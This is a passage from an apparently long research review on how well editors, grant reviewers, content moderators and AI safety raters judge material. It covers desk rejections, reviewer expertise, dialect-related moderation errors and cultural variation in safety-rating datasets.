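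Chance could explain much of why the journals missed all 14 of the top papers. They accepted only 62 of the 808 papers that were eventually published, or about 8%. If they had picked those 62 at random, they would have expected to get about one of the top 14, and would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. The result suggests that editors had little ability to find the best papers, but it doesn't show that they avoided them. If editors had been three times as likely to accept a future top paper as an average one, they would have had only about a 3% chance of missing all 14.

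Only 12 of the 722 desk rejections, less than 2%, were of papers in the top 14, so an editor looking back over them would rarely find a paper of that rank. But those 12 were 86% of the top papers. The two percentages differ so much because top papers are rare.

### What the citations leave out

Citations are also a proxy, and the editors weren't trying to maximise them. Bloom writes that *The BMJ*'s research editors consider factors such as a paper's potential effect on clinical practice and how broad its interest is. A laboratory method that thousands of researchers later use could be a poor choice for a journal read by family doctors. Siler and his co-authors acknowledge that some rejected papers may have suited specialist journals better. *Physics Today* adds that highly technical articles tend to receive fewer citations even when they have more scientific value.

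The rejected manuscripts may also have changed before publication, since authors often revise after a rejection and the next journal's reviewers ask for further changes. An editor could have been right to reject a draft that later became an excellent article.

Citation counts are also biased in the editors' favour, because an article in *The Lancet* gets citations partly for being in *The Lancet*. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* gets round this problem by comparing rejected papers with others in the journals that eventually published them. It reports that rejected manuscripts gained only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the same journal. The editors and reviewers who rejected them were therefore detecting a real difference, at least in how much interest the papers would attract.

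Two other findings support the editors without relying on citations. Lee, Boyd and colleagues' 2006 study had two trained readers score the methods of 123 manuscripts, comparing accepted papers with outright rejections of the same study design from the same journal. Each extra 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 2 went with 39% higher odds of acceptance. (The accepted papers had passed outside review as well, so the desk can't take all the credit.)

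The second finding is about p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until a result just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) found that results just past the threshold were more common in manuscripts that editors rejected without review than in those they sent out for review. An editor can notice a suspiciously marginal result without knowing much about the topic.

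Siler, Lee and Bero didn't vary the editors' time or knowledge, or measure how well each editor knew a paper's subject. So the 12 desk rejections could have come from haste, ignorance of the topic or a sensible view of what readers wanted. It is also unclear whether specialists would have done better, since the journals rejected two of the top 14 papers after sending them to outside reviewers.

### Filtering and ranking

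A journal's first screening can filter out unacceptable papers and rank acceptable ones by merit. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 published experiments in working peer-review systems, including some on reviewers' expertise. He concludes that peer review filters out unacceptable submissions more reliably than it ranks the better ones.

His explanation is that reviewers judge new work using existing knowledge and rarely repeat the analysis, so they rely on signs such as the choice of method and consistency with earlier results. These signs are least informative about work at the edge of current knowledge. The experiments mostly concern full peer review, but the argument seems to apply even more to an editor who reads quickly and knows the topic less well.

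*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports a similar pattern for papers submitted in 2014 to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers' quality scores did not correlate with later citations among accepted papers, and correlated only weakly among rejected ones. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. The difference between the two groups may be partly statistical, because accepted papers all had fairly high scores and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to see. Still, these papers had gone through full review, so a desk editor could hardly expect to predict citations better.

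In economics, by contrast, papers that reviewers recommended more strongly were more likely to end up among the 2% most cited. Clancy's *What does peer review know* describes this finding by Card and DellaVigna, who could follow rejected papers because economists usually post drafts before publication. So specialists who read a paper properly can rank papers to some extent, which makes it a greater loss when a journal rejects papers before any specialist has read them.

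How much good work the first screening turns away depends on how many papers the editor rejects. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 300 have serious faults that the editor reliably spots. Another 20 are outstanding, but the editor can't tell them from the other 680 sound ones.

| Papers rejected at the desk | Sound papers among them | Outstanding papers lost, on average |
|---|---|---|
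| 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 200 | about 6 |
| 750 | 450 | about 13 |

The editor's skill is the same in every row. But after the first 300 rejections, there are no papers left that a quick reading can identify as bad, so the editor is choosing among sound papers more or less by luck. Many leading journals reject well over half of their submissions before peer review, so they are probably using a quick reading to rank sound papers as well as to remove bad ones.

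Editors have a reason to turn papers away before outside review. Most manuscripts sent to outside reviewers at the three biomedical journals received two to four reports. Sending out 700 papers instead of 250 would therefore require 900 to 1,800 more reports, all from specialists with other work to do. A journal with room for 60 papers would also still have to reject most of the 700, however well it chose.

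Editors can lose exceptional papers even when they judge the odds correctly. EASE, an association of science editors, summarises a warning from Siler and his co-authors that raising the average quality of published work may increase the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding papers. Suppose a conventional paper is certain to get 20 citations, while an odd one has a 10% chance of getting 105 and a 90% chance of getting 5. The odd paper would get 15 on average, so an editor who wants the highest average should reject it. Rejecting every paper like it raises the journal's average, but also turns away the roughly one in ten that would get 105 citations.

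If a journal only wants to screen papers, editors may be enough. Lortie, Allesina and colleagues (2013), in *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that ecology and evolution papers sent to outside reviewers were cited no more over five years than papers that only editors had reviewed. This suggests that editors working alone don't accept much weaker work. But the comparison doesn't show how much good work they reject, because it included only published papers.

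### Would another editor have decided differently?

Ten editors at the journal *Biological Conservation* agreed with one another more often than they would have by chance. In a test described in *Are scientific editors reliable gatekeepers of the publication process*, they independently judged the same 40 manuscripts, and at least seven of the ten made the same decision on 73% of them. If each editor had tossed a coin, that would have happened on about 34%.

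So the editors were fairly consistent, even though some were judging papers outside their usual topics. But when a paper had been desk-rejected the year before, on average 30% of the editors would have sent it out for review, so an author's chances depended noticeably on which editor handled the paper. Agreement also doesn't prove that editors are right, because people who rely on the same proxy will make the same mistakes.

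One such cue may be the authors' standing. The University of Vermont describes an analysis of more than 110,000 papers submitted to *Science* and *Science Advances* between 2015 and 2020. Editors screened out about 80% of submissions to *Science* and over 70% of those to *Science Advances*. The overall acceptance rate was 11.6% for papers from the most prestigious institutions and 3.4% for those from the least prestigious.

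Better institutions may simply produce better papers, and the Vermont researchers had no measure of the manuscripts' quality. They noticed that authors from elite institutions had more rejections after outside review. This could be because more of their papers got that far. But if their rate of rejection at that stage was also higher, it suggests that editors gave well-known names the benefit of the doubt. Sam Zhang, the lead author, suspects that both quality and status play a part, and wants journals to test this by hiding authors' names from editors.

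Mistakes at this stage are hard to discover. Nikolic argues in *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* that the editorial decisions that depend most on personal judgment are also the hardest to check, and that journals should record the reasons for these decisions and measure their reliability. A journal could start by sending a random one in 50 of its desk rejections to reviewers anyway. If it desk-rejects 10,000 papers a year, reviewers would get 200 extra papers, enough to estimate roughly how many sound papers the journal turns away.

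### More submissions, and screening by AI

*Science* and *Science Advances* together received more than 50,000 submissions in 2025, up from an average of about 22,000 a year in the earlier data. Editors then sent about a quarter of submissions, or 5,500 a year, to outside reviewers. If the number of willing reviewers stayed the same, editors would now have to reject 89% of submissions without outside review.

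How much harm this does depends on what the extra papers are like. If most are careless work mass-produced with AI, a filter can remove them without losing much, but if many are sound, or merely look sound, editors have to do more of the ranking they are bad at.

AI might help journals screen papers. A program could check whether every clinical trial describes how patients were assigned to groups, without judging whether the trial matters. Boudreau lists automated filtering among the priorities for future experiments. *Tenure Under Pressure*, which simulates AI's effects on academic publishing, leaves AI screening out of its baseline and assumes that journals desk-reject 70%, 50% or 30% of papers, depending on the journal's prestige.

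If many journals used the same AI model to rank sound papers, they could also all reject the same unusual paper, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. At present, an author whose unusual paper fails to impress one editor can try another. Other journals eventually published 757 of the 946 manuscripts that the three medical journals had rejected.

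## Are reviewers harsher or more lenient when the work is far from their own field?

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) found that reviewers gave higher scores to proposals further from their own work. This effect is usually hard to measure because funders and editors choose reviewers for their knowledge of the subject. If specialists give a proposal a low score, they may be strict, or the funder may have sent them the doubtful cases. The study avoided this problem by assigning reviewers at random.

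### How the experiment worked

A US medical school held a competition for short research proposals on endocrine diseases, which involve the body's hormones. It received 150 single-author proposals, averaging about six pages. The best 12 won $2,500 each.

The reviewers were 142 researchers at the same university, with an average of 101 publications each. About a third had published on endocrine disease, another third hadn't but had written a paper with someone who had, and the rest had done neither. Each reviewer received 15 proposals at random and scored their likely impact from 1 to 10, so each proposal got about 14 scores. Reviewers worked alone and did not see the authors' names. Boudreau and colleagues varied how well reviewers knew the topic, but not how much time they had.

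To measure the distance between a reviewer and a proposal, they used the subject headings under which the US National Library of Medicine indexes medical papers. A professional librarian gave each proposal about 12 of the 26,579 headings. For each reviewer, the researchers counted how many of that person's papers carried each heading. The proposal and the reviewer then each had a list of numbers, *p* and *r*, and the cosine distance between the two lists is

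1 − Σ*p*ₖ*r*ₖ / (√Σ*p*ₖ² × √Σ*r*ₖ²).

The distance is 0 if both have the same mix of subjects and 1 if they have no heading in common. Here is an invented example with four headings:

| | Thyroid | Children | Ultrasound | Kidney | Distance from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Reviewer A's papers | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Reviewer B's papers | 0 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 0.94 |

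Reviewer B has more papers but is much further from the proposal, because distance depends only on the mix of subjects. Boudreau and colleagues then ranked all 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs from closest to most distant. The measure is imperfect, since a researcher may know a topic well without having published on it.

Some reviewers are also stricter than others, whatever they read. *Why do reviewers disagree?* cites earlier research in which people who rated many applications tended to be stricter and more reliable than people who rated few. And some proposals are simply better. Boudreau and colleagues removed both differences with fixed effects, which means estimating a separate allowance for every reviewer and every proposal:

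score = *β* × distance + reviewer's allowance + proposal's allowance + chance.

Two reviewers and two proposals are enough to see how this works:

| | Proposal P | Proposal Q |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 5 (close) | 7 (distant) |
| Reviewer 2 | 7 (distant) | 7 (close) |

The two distant scores add up to 14 and the two close scores to 12. Each sum includes each reviewer and each proposal once, so neither a strict reviewer nor a strong proposal can explain the gap. Leaving chance aside, distance must have added one point to each distant score.

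### How much distance mattered

In the real data, moving from the closest reviewer to the most distant raised the score by 0.86 points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true effect is probably between about 0.2 and 1.5 points. The estimate is about half the standard deviation of 1.7 that remained in the scores after allowing for differences between reviewers and between proposals. The expected difference between a reviewer a quarter of the way along the range of distances and one three quarters of the way along is 0.43 points.

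This leniency does little harm if every proposal gets a similar mix of reviewers and the funder awards a fixed number of grants, because all the scores rise together. But if one proposal went to reviewers from the closest quarter of the range and an equally good one went to reviewers from the most distant quarter, the second would score about 0.65 points higher just because of who read it. Leniency also matters when there is a fixed pass mark, since distant reviewers would let more proposals through.

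Boudreau and colleagues also compared the ranking from all reviewers with a ranking from only the closest experts. On average, a proposal's position differed by 31.8 places out of 150. This is a large difference, since two unrelated rankings would differ by about 50 places. Part of it must be chance, because a ranking based on fewer scores is less stable. But when they adjusted the experts' scores to reduce this noise, the experts' ranking of the best proposals moved further from the ranking from all reviewers. This suggests that specialists see differences between good proposals that other reviewers miss.

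### Why specialists might be harsher

Boudreau and colleagues prefer the explanation that specialists notice more, and that much of what they notice is bad. Any scientist can often see a proposal's strengths, but its flaws may be visible only to someone who knows the topic. For instance, a plan to measure the hormone cortisol from a single blood sample may sound sensible to a kidney researcher, but an endocrinologist knows that cortisol rises and falls over the day, so one sample may reveal little.

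They tested two rival explanations, one of which is that reviewers from distant fields guess more. Guessing should make their scores vary more without raising the average, but the average rose and the scores did not vary more.

The pattern of scores is evidence against the other explanation, that specialists mark down competitors out of self-interest. Self-interest would probably cause a sudden drop in scores for proposals very close to the reviewer's own work, or especially harsh scores for proposals that were both close and novel. Instead, scores rose steadily with distance, and the effect did not clearly depend on novelty or on the reviewer's seniority. When Boudreau and colleagues let the effect differ between reviewers, it averaged 1.48 points with a standard deviation of 0.61, which implies that about 99% of reviewers were more lenient toward proposals further from their own work.

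The evidence against self-interest is weaker than the evidence against guesswork. The novelty test used only 689 of the pairs and had a standard error of 1.06 points, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as that of distance. Another possibility is that reviewers give unfamiliar work the benefit of the doubt. Scores alone don't show whether a reviewer saw no flaws or suspected some but didn't feel qualified to take off marks.

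Reviewers who knew the topic were also no more receptive to unusual ideas. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by how many of a proposal's pairs of subject headings had never appeared together on a published paper. Scores rose with a little novelty but fell for the most novel fifth of proposals, and reviewers close to the topic and far from it responded in much the same way. This is only a correlation, because nobody can assign novelty at random, and very novel ideas may be worse on average. But it gives little reason to expect that specialists would accept the unconventional papers that editors desk-reject.

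The larger limit is that nobody knows how good the proposals really were. If a specialist gave a proposal 5 and a distant reviewer gave it nearly 6, the specialist could have been too harsh or the distant reviewer too generous. The experiment therefore shows which reviewers were harsher, but not whose scores were more accurate. All the reviewers were also accomplished medical researchers, and lay people might behave differently.

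These results seem to conflict with the evidence from Wikipedia, where reviewers probably err mostly by rejecting good drafts. The likely reason is that Wikipedia reviewers look for proof of importance, while grant reviewers read a plausible plan and take off marks for faults. Reviewers who don't know the field can miss the proof in a Wikipedia draft, which makes them too strict, or the faults in a grant proposal, which makes them too lenient.

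### When reviewers know the applicants

In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) looked for the same effect in real funding decisions, where reviewers could see the applicants' names. They analysed 1,450 evaluations of 725 biomedical applications. According to The Scientist's *Tough Crowd*, the harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew the field best. This supports the earlier result, but less firmly than a second experiment would, because the reviewers were not assigned at random and rated their own expertise.

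By contrast, the economist Danielle Li found that committees at the US National Institutes of Health were more likely to fund proposals that cited their members' work, according to Boudreau and colleagues. Members knew who the applicants were and discussed the proposals openly, so they may have favoured people they knew. Yet the committees' decisions on these proposals also matched a citation-based measure of quality more closely than their other decisions did. Reviewers close to a proposal may be both better informed about it and more inclined to favour it. Hiding applicants' names should reduce the favouritism, which might be why only the harshness remained in the medical school's competition.

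Reviews by outsiders aren't necessarily rated worse. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) covers a radio observatory where applicants for telescope time review one another's proposals. Reviews from people with limited knowledge of the topic received about the same quality ratings as reviews from people who called it their own field. But a quality rating might not reveal that a clear and helpful review missed a serious flaw.

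### How many errors reviewers find

Researchers can check what reviewers miss by planting errors in a paper. Godlee, Gale and Martyn did this at the *BMJ* in 1998, according to Boudreau's review of peer-review experiments. They inserted eight errors into the design, analysis and interpretation of a paper on cognitive impairment and mortality in older people, which the journal had already accepted. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 returned a report.

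On average, reviewers mentioned about two of the eight errors. Only 10% mentioned four or more, and 16% mentioned none. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a later, larger experiment in which *BMJ* reviewers found an average of about 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors in each of three papers.

Several reviewers together should catch more errors than one. If each had an independent one-in-four chance of catching any given error, three reviewers would catch about 58% of the errors, and eight would catch about 90%. Real groups probably do worse, because some errors are harder to spot and reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

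These figures may understate what reviewers noticed, since a reviewer who has found two fatal errors has little reason to list six more. Neither experiment varied the reviewers' time or compared specialists with outsiders, so it is unclear how much more a specialist would have found.

Godlee and her co-authors also hid the authors' names from some reviewers. This roughly halved the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection, but made no difference to the number of errors found. Reviewers can therefore be harsher without noticing more, which may also be true of the specialists at the medical school, who gave lower scores.

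### Adding a specialist to the usual reviewers

Some journals have tested whether it helps to add a reviewer with skills the others may lack. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) describes a trial at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. Every paper went to two clinical reviewers. Some papers, chosen at random, also went to a statistical reviewer, some had clinical reviewers who received a suggestion to use a reporting checklist, and some got both.

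Two assessors who didn't know which group each paper was in scored the first and final versions of 115 papers on 36 aspects of quality. The first versions averaged 84.5 on a scale from 36 to 180.

| Added to the two clinical reviewers | Average improvement in score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 |
| Checklist | 4.7 |
| Statistical reviewer | 9.1 |
| Both | 11.3 |

Overall, adding a statistical reviewer raised the papers' scores by 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). The checklist raised them by 0.9 points, which could have been chance. The statistical reviewer's effect is clear but modest, at less than a third of the standard deviation of the papers' starting scores. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines this trial with a smaller, earlier one at the same journal and also finds a benefit.

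Boudreau points out that papers with a statistical reviewer got an extra reader as well as statistical expertise. Some of the largest gains were in quantitative methods and study design, which suggests that the expertise mattered. But organisation and style also improved, and any careful third reader might have helped with those.

The same problem affects a larger trial at *The BMJ*, *BMJ Open* and *BMJ Medicine*. In *Improving peer review of systematic reviews and related review types*, Rethlefsen, Schroter and colleagues (2025) studied 400 papers that gather all the existing research on a question. The quality of such a paper depends on its literature search, which librarians are trained to judge. For a random half of the papers, editors invited a librarian or information specialist as well as the usual reviewers.

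Blinded assessors then checked the searches in the first revised versions. The share with adequate reporting was 4.4 percentage points higher in the librarian group, which could easily have been chance. The trial's preprint reports a 16-point improvement on one item, the dates of the search, but the researchers tested several items, so one result isn't strong evidence. The difference in rejections was clearer. Editors rejected 98 papers in the librarian group after review and 70 in the other, a difference of 13.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 23.8).

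Rethlefsen and colleagues concluded that inviting librarians did not improve the searches, though it may have led to more rejections. Boudreau disagrees. He considers the rejections important in themselves, because they show that the librarians changed editors' decisions. He also objects to the comparison of searches, because the assessors scored only the 166 papers that came back revised. If the librarians' advice had led editors to reject the papers with the worst searches, the papers left in the two groups would no longer have been comparable.

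Boudreau is right that this spoils the comparison, but his suggestion that it could have hidden a benefit seems backwards. Removing the papers with the worst searches would leave better searches in the librarian group, making the librarians look more useful than they were. So the lack of a clear improvement is harder to explain away than he implies.

An extra reviewer of any kind could in principle have produced the whole difference in rejection rates. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of raising a serious objection, and the editor rejects a paper whenever anyone does. The editor would then reject 36% of papers with two reviewers and 49% with three, close to the actual rates of about 35% and 49%. A trial that replaced one of the usual reviewers with a librarian would avoid this problem. More rejections also don't mean better decisions. Boudreau suggests scoring the original submissions,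 which would at least show whether the additional rejected papers had poor searches.

Librarians seem to be demanding reviewers. *Librarians as methodological peer reviewers for systematic reviews*, a survey, found that librarians who had peer reviewed systematic reviews overwhelmingly recommended rejection or revision. Rethlefsen, Price and Schroter followed up the trial in *Librarian and Information Specialist Perceptions of Peer Reviewing Systematic Reviews* and found that two thirds of the librarians who answered believed they had influenced the editors.

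Librarians were also hard to recruit. For several papers, editors had to send 8 to 11 invitations before one accepted, and about 18% of the papers assigned to have a librarian reviewer never got one. In focus groups after the trial, librarians said the main barrier to reviewing was lack of time, followed by feeling intimidated. Editors may therefore have to decide on a paper without a reviewer from the specialty they know they need.

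### Whether specialists predict better

*Expert Predictions and Errors in Research Funding Decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) compares reviewers' evaluations of a large sample of grant proposals with what the projects later achieved. Reviewers' evaluations did not predict results in general, but those of reviewers with high expertise in the proposal's domain did. These experts were also biased in favour of their own domain, the opposite of what Boudreau and colleagues found.

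Both findings about experts can be true, because an expert might correctly judge that one thyroid project is better than another but score all thyroid projects too highly. Franzoni and colleagues could observe results only for funded projects, so they first modelled the decision to fund and then the results, measured by publications, citations and online attention. They did not assign reviewers at random, so the experts may have received proposals whose results were easier to predict.

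A newer trial deals with that problem. Franzoni (2025), in *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, registered the following design in December 2025:

1. The researchers compare each reviewer's publications with the text of the proposals. To be eligible, a reviewer must be at least minimally competent, with one or more proposals close to their own work and one or more far from it.
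2. They randomly assign each reviewer to a close or a distant proposal.
3. The reviewer predicts the project's results, such as publications, citations, press coverage and clinical collaborations.
4. The researchers compare the predictions with what happened. The smaller the difference, the better the reviewer did.

The trial varies how well reviewers know the topic. Unlike the medical school's experiment, it also measures who is right. Franzoni planned at least 490 observations.

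She also planned to test whether averaging predictions makes up for a lack of expertise. Suppose a project produces 10 papers, and two reviewers predicted 6 and 16. They are off by 4 and 6, or 5 on average, but the average of their predictions is 11, which is off by only 1. Averaging helps because the two reviewers err in opposite directions. If distant reviewers are all too optimistic, it will help much less.

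*Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* (Franzoni and Stanaj, 2026) notes that studies of forecasting in general have found little or no advantage from knowing the topic. Franzoni and Stanaj expected their own trial to run until mid-March 2026, but do not appear to have published results by early December. The trial will cover only projects that were carried out, because the others have no results to predict, so it can't show directly whether specialists are better at recognising proposals that nobody should fund.

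## What goes wrong when raters do not know the language or the culture?

In April 2021, two months after a military coup in Myanmar, a Facebook user posted in Burmese about ways to keep money from the new regime. One suggestion was to give tax revenue to a group of legislators who opposed the coup. About half a million people viewed the post and no user reported it, but Facebook removed it as hate speech against Chinese people.

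### One word in a Burmese post

The user appealed to an independent board that can overrule the company. The Oversight Board's *Myanmar bot* decision concerns a single sentence about people in Hong Kong who had moved their banking to Britain. In Facebook's translation, they did so "because the fucking Chinese tortured them". The sentence contains three expressions that matter:

- "$", which Facebook read as short for *sout*, a swear word
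- *ta-yote*, which can mean either China as a state or Chinese people
- a word for what *ta-yote* had done to people in Hong Kong, which can mean torture or persecution

Facebook's rules prohibited swearing at people because of their national origin, but not swearing at countries, so the verdict depended on whether *ta-yote* meant China or Chinese people. The rest of the sentence is about putting bank accounts out of reach, which makes sense as a complaint about a government but hardly as one about ordinary Chinese people. The Oversight Board consulted two Burmese translators, one inside Myanmar and one outside, and both said without expressing any doubt that the word referred to the state. They also noticed terms that Myanmar's government and the Chinese embassy use for each other, which someone using a dictionary would probably miss. The Board overturned the removal.

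The user had asked for a reviewer who understood the language, but all four reviewers who judged the post a violation belonged to Facebook's Burmese team. They were working under an unpublished rule that swearing at "the Chinese" counted as an attack on people unless the user made clear that they meant only the state. Facebook explained that intent is difficult to determine at scale. The rule saves reviewers time, but it makes false rejections more likely in a language that uses the same word for the state and the people.

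Facebook found the post while collecting training data:

1. Software picked a reshared copy of the post for a reviewer to label, as an example for Facebook's automatic classifier.
2. The reviewer labelled the copy as hate speech, and Facebook deleted it.
3. A bot then found the original and sent it to two more reviewers, who agreed.
4. The user appealed within Facebook, and a fourth reviewer upheld the removal.

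The four verdicts matched, but all four reviewers were applying the same rule. The mistake could also have spread, because the classifier would have learned to treat similar posts as violations. The Board told Facebook to mark the post as acceptable if the company used it in training.

### Who moderates posts in Arabic, Kiswahili and Quechua

Moderators elsewhere often lack the language as well. For *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, Elswah (2024) interviewed 14 people, six of them current or former Arabic moderators. Outsourcing firms had hired the moderators based on moderate English and an interview, then sent them posts from any Arab country. This matters because Arabic dialects differ. The word *qar'a*, for example, means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. New moderators did take a dialect test, but those interviewed for *Content Moderation in the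 Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) said it was easy to pass.

A report on Kiswahili by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a US non-profit, describes a similar problem in Nairobi. Firms there hired mostly Kenyans, who also had to judge posts from Tanzania, where people use the language differently. One former moderator would ask the quality analyst about an unclear Tanzanian post, but the analyst was also Kenyan, and told the moderator to make a decision and discuss it later in training. If the decision was wrong, the moderator lost marks. A checker who has the same gap in knowledge as the moderator will miss many errors.

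Moderators also have very little time. A TikTok moderator told Elswah about reviewing roughly 170 videos a day, with 20 seconds to a minute for each decision. According to Elswah and colleagues, other moderators reported reviewing 700 to 1,000 items a day, which would leave 25 to 36 seconds for each in seven working hours. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inside the hidden battles of Africa's gig workers* describes a time limit in Kenya that fell from 70 seconds to 50. In *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*, Chamisa (2026) describes a TikTok moderator, Bereket Tsegay, who spent his days reviewing videos he could not understand.

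These accounts come from interviews, and nobody varied the moderators' time or knowledge. They are better evidence of how the work is organised than of how often it goes wrong.

### Errors in both directions

Moderators who don't know a language well have to rely on lists of forbidden words, translations and written rules. They use forbidden words as a proxy for harm, just as Wikipedia reviewers use press coverage as a proxy for importance. This leads them to wrongly reject harmless posts that contain a listed word and wrongly accept harmful posts that contain none.

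Former moderators of posts in Quechua, a group of indigenous languages in South America, told Elswah and colleagues that they had wrongly left some harmful posts up. Their rules were in Spanish, and the insults in those posts had no Spanish equivalent, so no rule clearly applied. Some users had noticed how little moderation there was and posted in Quechua to avoid it.

Meta made a false rejection when it hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results. During the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, people used the hashtag widely in posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Meta hid it because a worker in its outsourced services had copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Almost any Muslim reviewer would have recognised the name of the mosque.

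BSR, a consultancy that Meta commissioned to review its conduct during the crisis, found wrongful removals and harmful posts left up in both Arabic and Hebrew. Wrongful removal was more common in Arabic, relative to the number of users, while failure to remove was more common in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and had just lost Hebrew-speaking staff. So which error was more common in each language depended partly on the tools and staff Meta had.

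BSR said Meta should investigate two possible causes of the wrongful removals in Arabic. Meta's classifiers might be less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, and posts might not have reached reviewers who knew the dialect. BSR did not establish how much either contributed. The number of cases rose as much as tenfold on the busiest days, so reviewers were short of time too.

### Does knowing the dialect make raters more accurate?

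In *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, Abu Farha and Magdy (2022) measured how dialect affects raters on a task with right answers. Five native Arabic speakers labelled each of 1,400 Arabic sentences whose writers had already stated the dialect and whether they were being sarcastic. The writer's statement was the right answer, so a rater who disagreed with it about sarcasm had misread the sentence, whatever the rater's values.

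The raters often failed even to recognise the dialect. The table gives the share of labels that were correct.

| Rater's own dialect | Egyptian text | Levantine text | Gulf text | Maghrebi text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 88% | 6% | 32% | 3% |
| Levantine | 53% | 29% | 61% | 42% |
| Gulf | 50% | 20% | 89% | 29% |
| Maghrebi | 43% | 11% | 47% | 42% |

Egyptian speakers recognised only 3% of the Maghrebi texts and labelled 56% of them Egyptian, so they may not have realised that they lacked the knowledge to judge them.

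The groups' overall F1 scores for detecting sarcasm ranged from 0.48 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of sarcastic sentences that raters caught with the share of their "sarcastic" labels that were right. Raters generally did best on their own dialect or on Egyptian, and they tended to do better when they had identified the dialect correctly.

These results support matching raters to dialects, but only 22 people took part, including one Gulf speaker, and only 54 sentences were Maghrebi. The study compared people with different knowledge and did not test the effect of time. A 2022 study by Bergman and Diab found that raters were more lenient about possible hate speech in their native dialect. Outsiders may therefore be more likely to label speech as hateful when they only partly understand it.

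### Datasets that record who the raters are

Developers of AI models collect safety ratings much as Facebook collected labels for its classifier. To find out whether culture affects these ratings, researchers need to know where the raters come from. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and their country.

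Two well-known datasets of chatbot ratings differ in how they assign conversations to raters. In DICES-990, about 52 raters from the United States and India judged each of 990 conversations. In PRISM, about 1,300 people from many countries each rated their own conversations. PRISM's raters come from more countries, but no two of them rated the same conversation, so a low score could reflect either the rater or the conversation.

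Saakyan and colleagues sorted raters into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values. They then fitted a model of this form:

rating = average + rater's tendency + item's tendency + effect of age, gender and ethnicity + effect of cultural zone + chance.

Adding cultural zone to a model that already included demographics improved it significantly in six of the eight datasets, but most of the effects were small. On average, it reduced the unexplained variation between raters by 4.6%. The largest reduction, 18.5%, was in CulturalFrames, a set of stereotype ratings for AI-generated images.

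They also looked for items that most raters in one cultural group would call unsafe and most raters in every other group would call safe. They used four broad groups, based on whether a country's values are more traditional or secular and whether people there put more weight on survival or self-expression.

| Dataset | Raters | Items | Ratings per item | Variation between raters explained by culture | Items unsafe to one group only |
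|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 119 | 990 | 52 | 6.5% | 13.1% |
| PRISM | about 1,300 | about 7,500 | 1 | 1.1% | not measurable |
| DIVE (AI-generated images) | 636 | 1,000 | 32 | none | 13.9% |
| D3 (offensive text) | about 4,300 | 4,554 | 30 | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| CREHate (toxic text) | about 1,000 | 1,580 | 26 | 1.1% | 11.1% |

For each group, Saakyan and colleagues estimated the probability *H* that a majority of its members would call an item unsafe. The score for group *q* is then

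*S*_q = *H*_q × the product of (1 − *H*) over all the other groups,

and an item counts as culturally sensitive if exactly one group scores above 0.5. One D3 item is an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. None of the 8 raters from the secular, self-expressive group called it offensive, but all 5 from the traditional, self-expressive group did. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate of "unsafe" as equally likely beforehand, *H* is 0.2% for the secular group and 98.4% for the traditional one. If these were the only two groups, the item would score 0.98.

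Roughly one item in ten passed this test, but the threshold is low. Suppose each of two groups has the minimum of three raters. If two raters in one group call an item unsafe and nobody in the other does, the item scores 0.64, which is enough to pass. With a threshold of 0.7, the share of culturally sensitive items falls to about 3%. The estimate may also be too low, because most of the datasets have few or no raters from some of the groups.

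Saakyan and colleagues call these items false negatives (false acceptances in this report) when a rater pool leaves out the group that objects. That label assumes the objection is right. The comment about the Church is easy to understand, so the two groups probably disagreed about whether such language is acceptable. When an item is harder to understand, the score alone can't show whether a group objected to the text or misread it.

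They also tested whether language models could stand in for the missing raters. On D3, which covers all four groups, the models did not consistently beat a program that called everything unsafe. These were small models, such as GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash, so today's best models may do better. Models trained to tell culturally sensitive items from harmless ones had F1 scores of 0.71 and 0.72, compared with about 0.67 for labelling every item sensitive. Such models could help a little in choosing which items to show to a more varied group of people.

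### How a majority vote erases the people who understood

Developers often combine several ratings by taking the majority. In the example about the Church, 5 of the 13 raters objected, so the combined label would be "safe" even though one group was unanimous. The minority is also outvoted when it is the only group that understood the item.

Suppose a post contains a threat that only speakers of one dialect recognise. They make up a share *k* of the rater pool and always call the post unsafe. Everyone else calls it unsafe with probability *g*, perhaps because the tone seems angry. A randomly chosen rater is then right with probability

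*k* + (1 − *k*)*g*.

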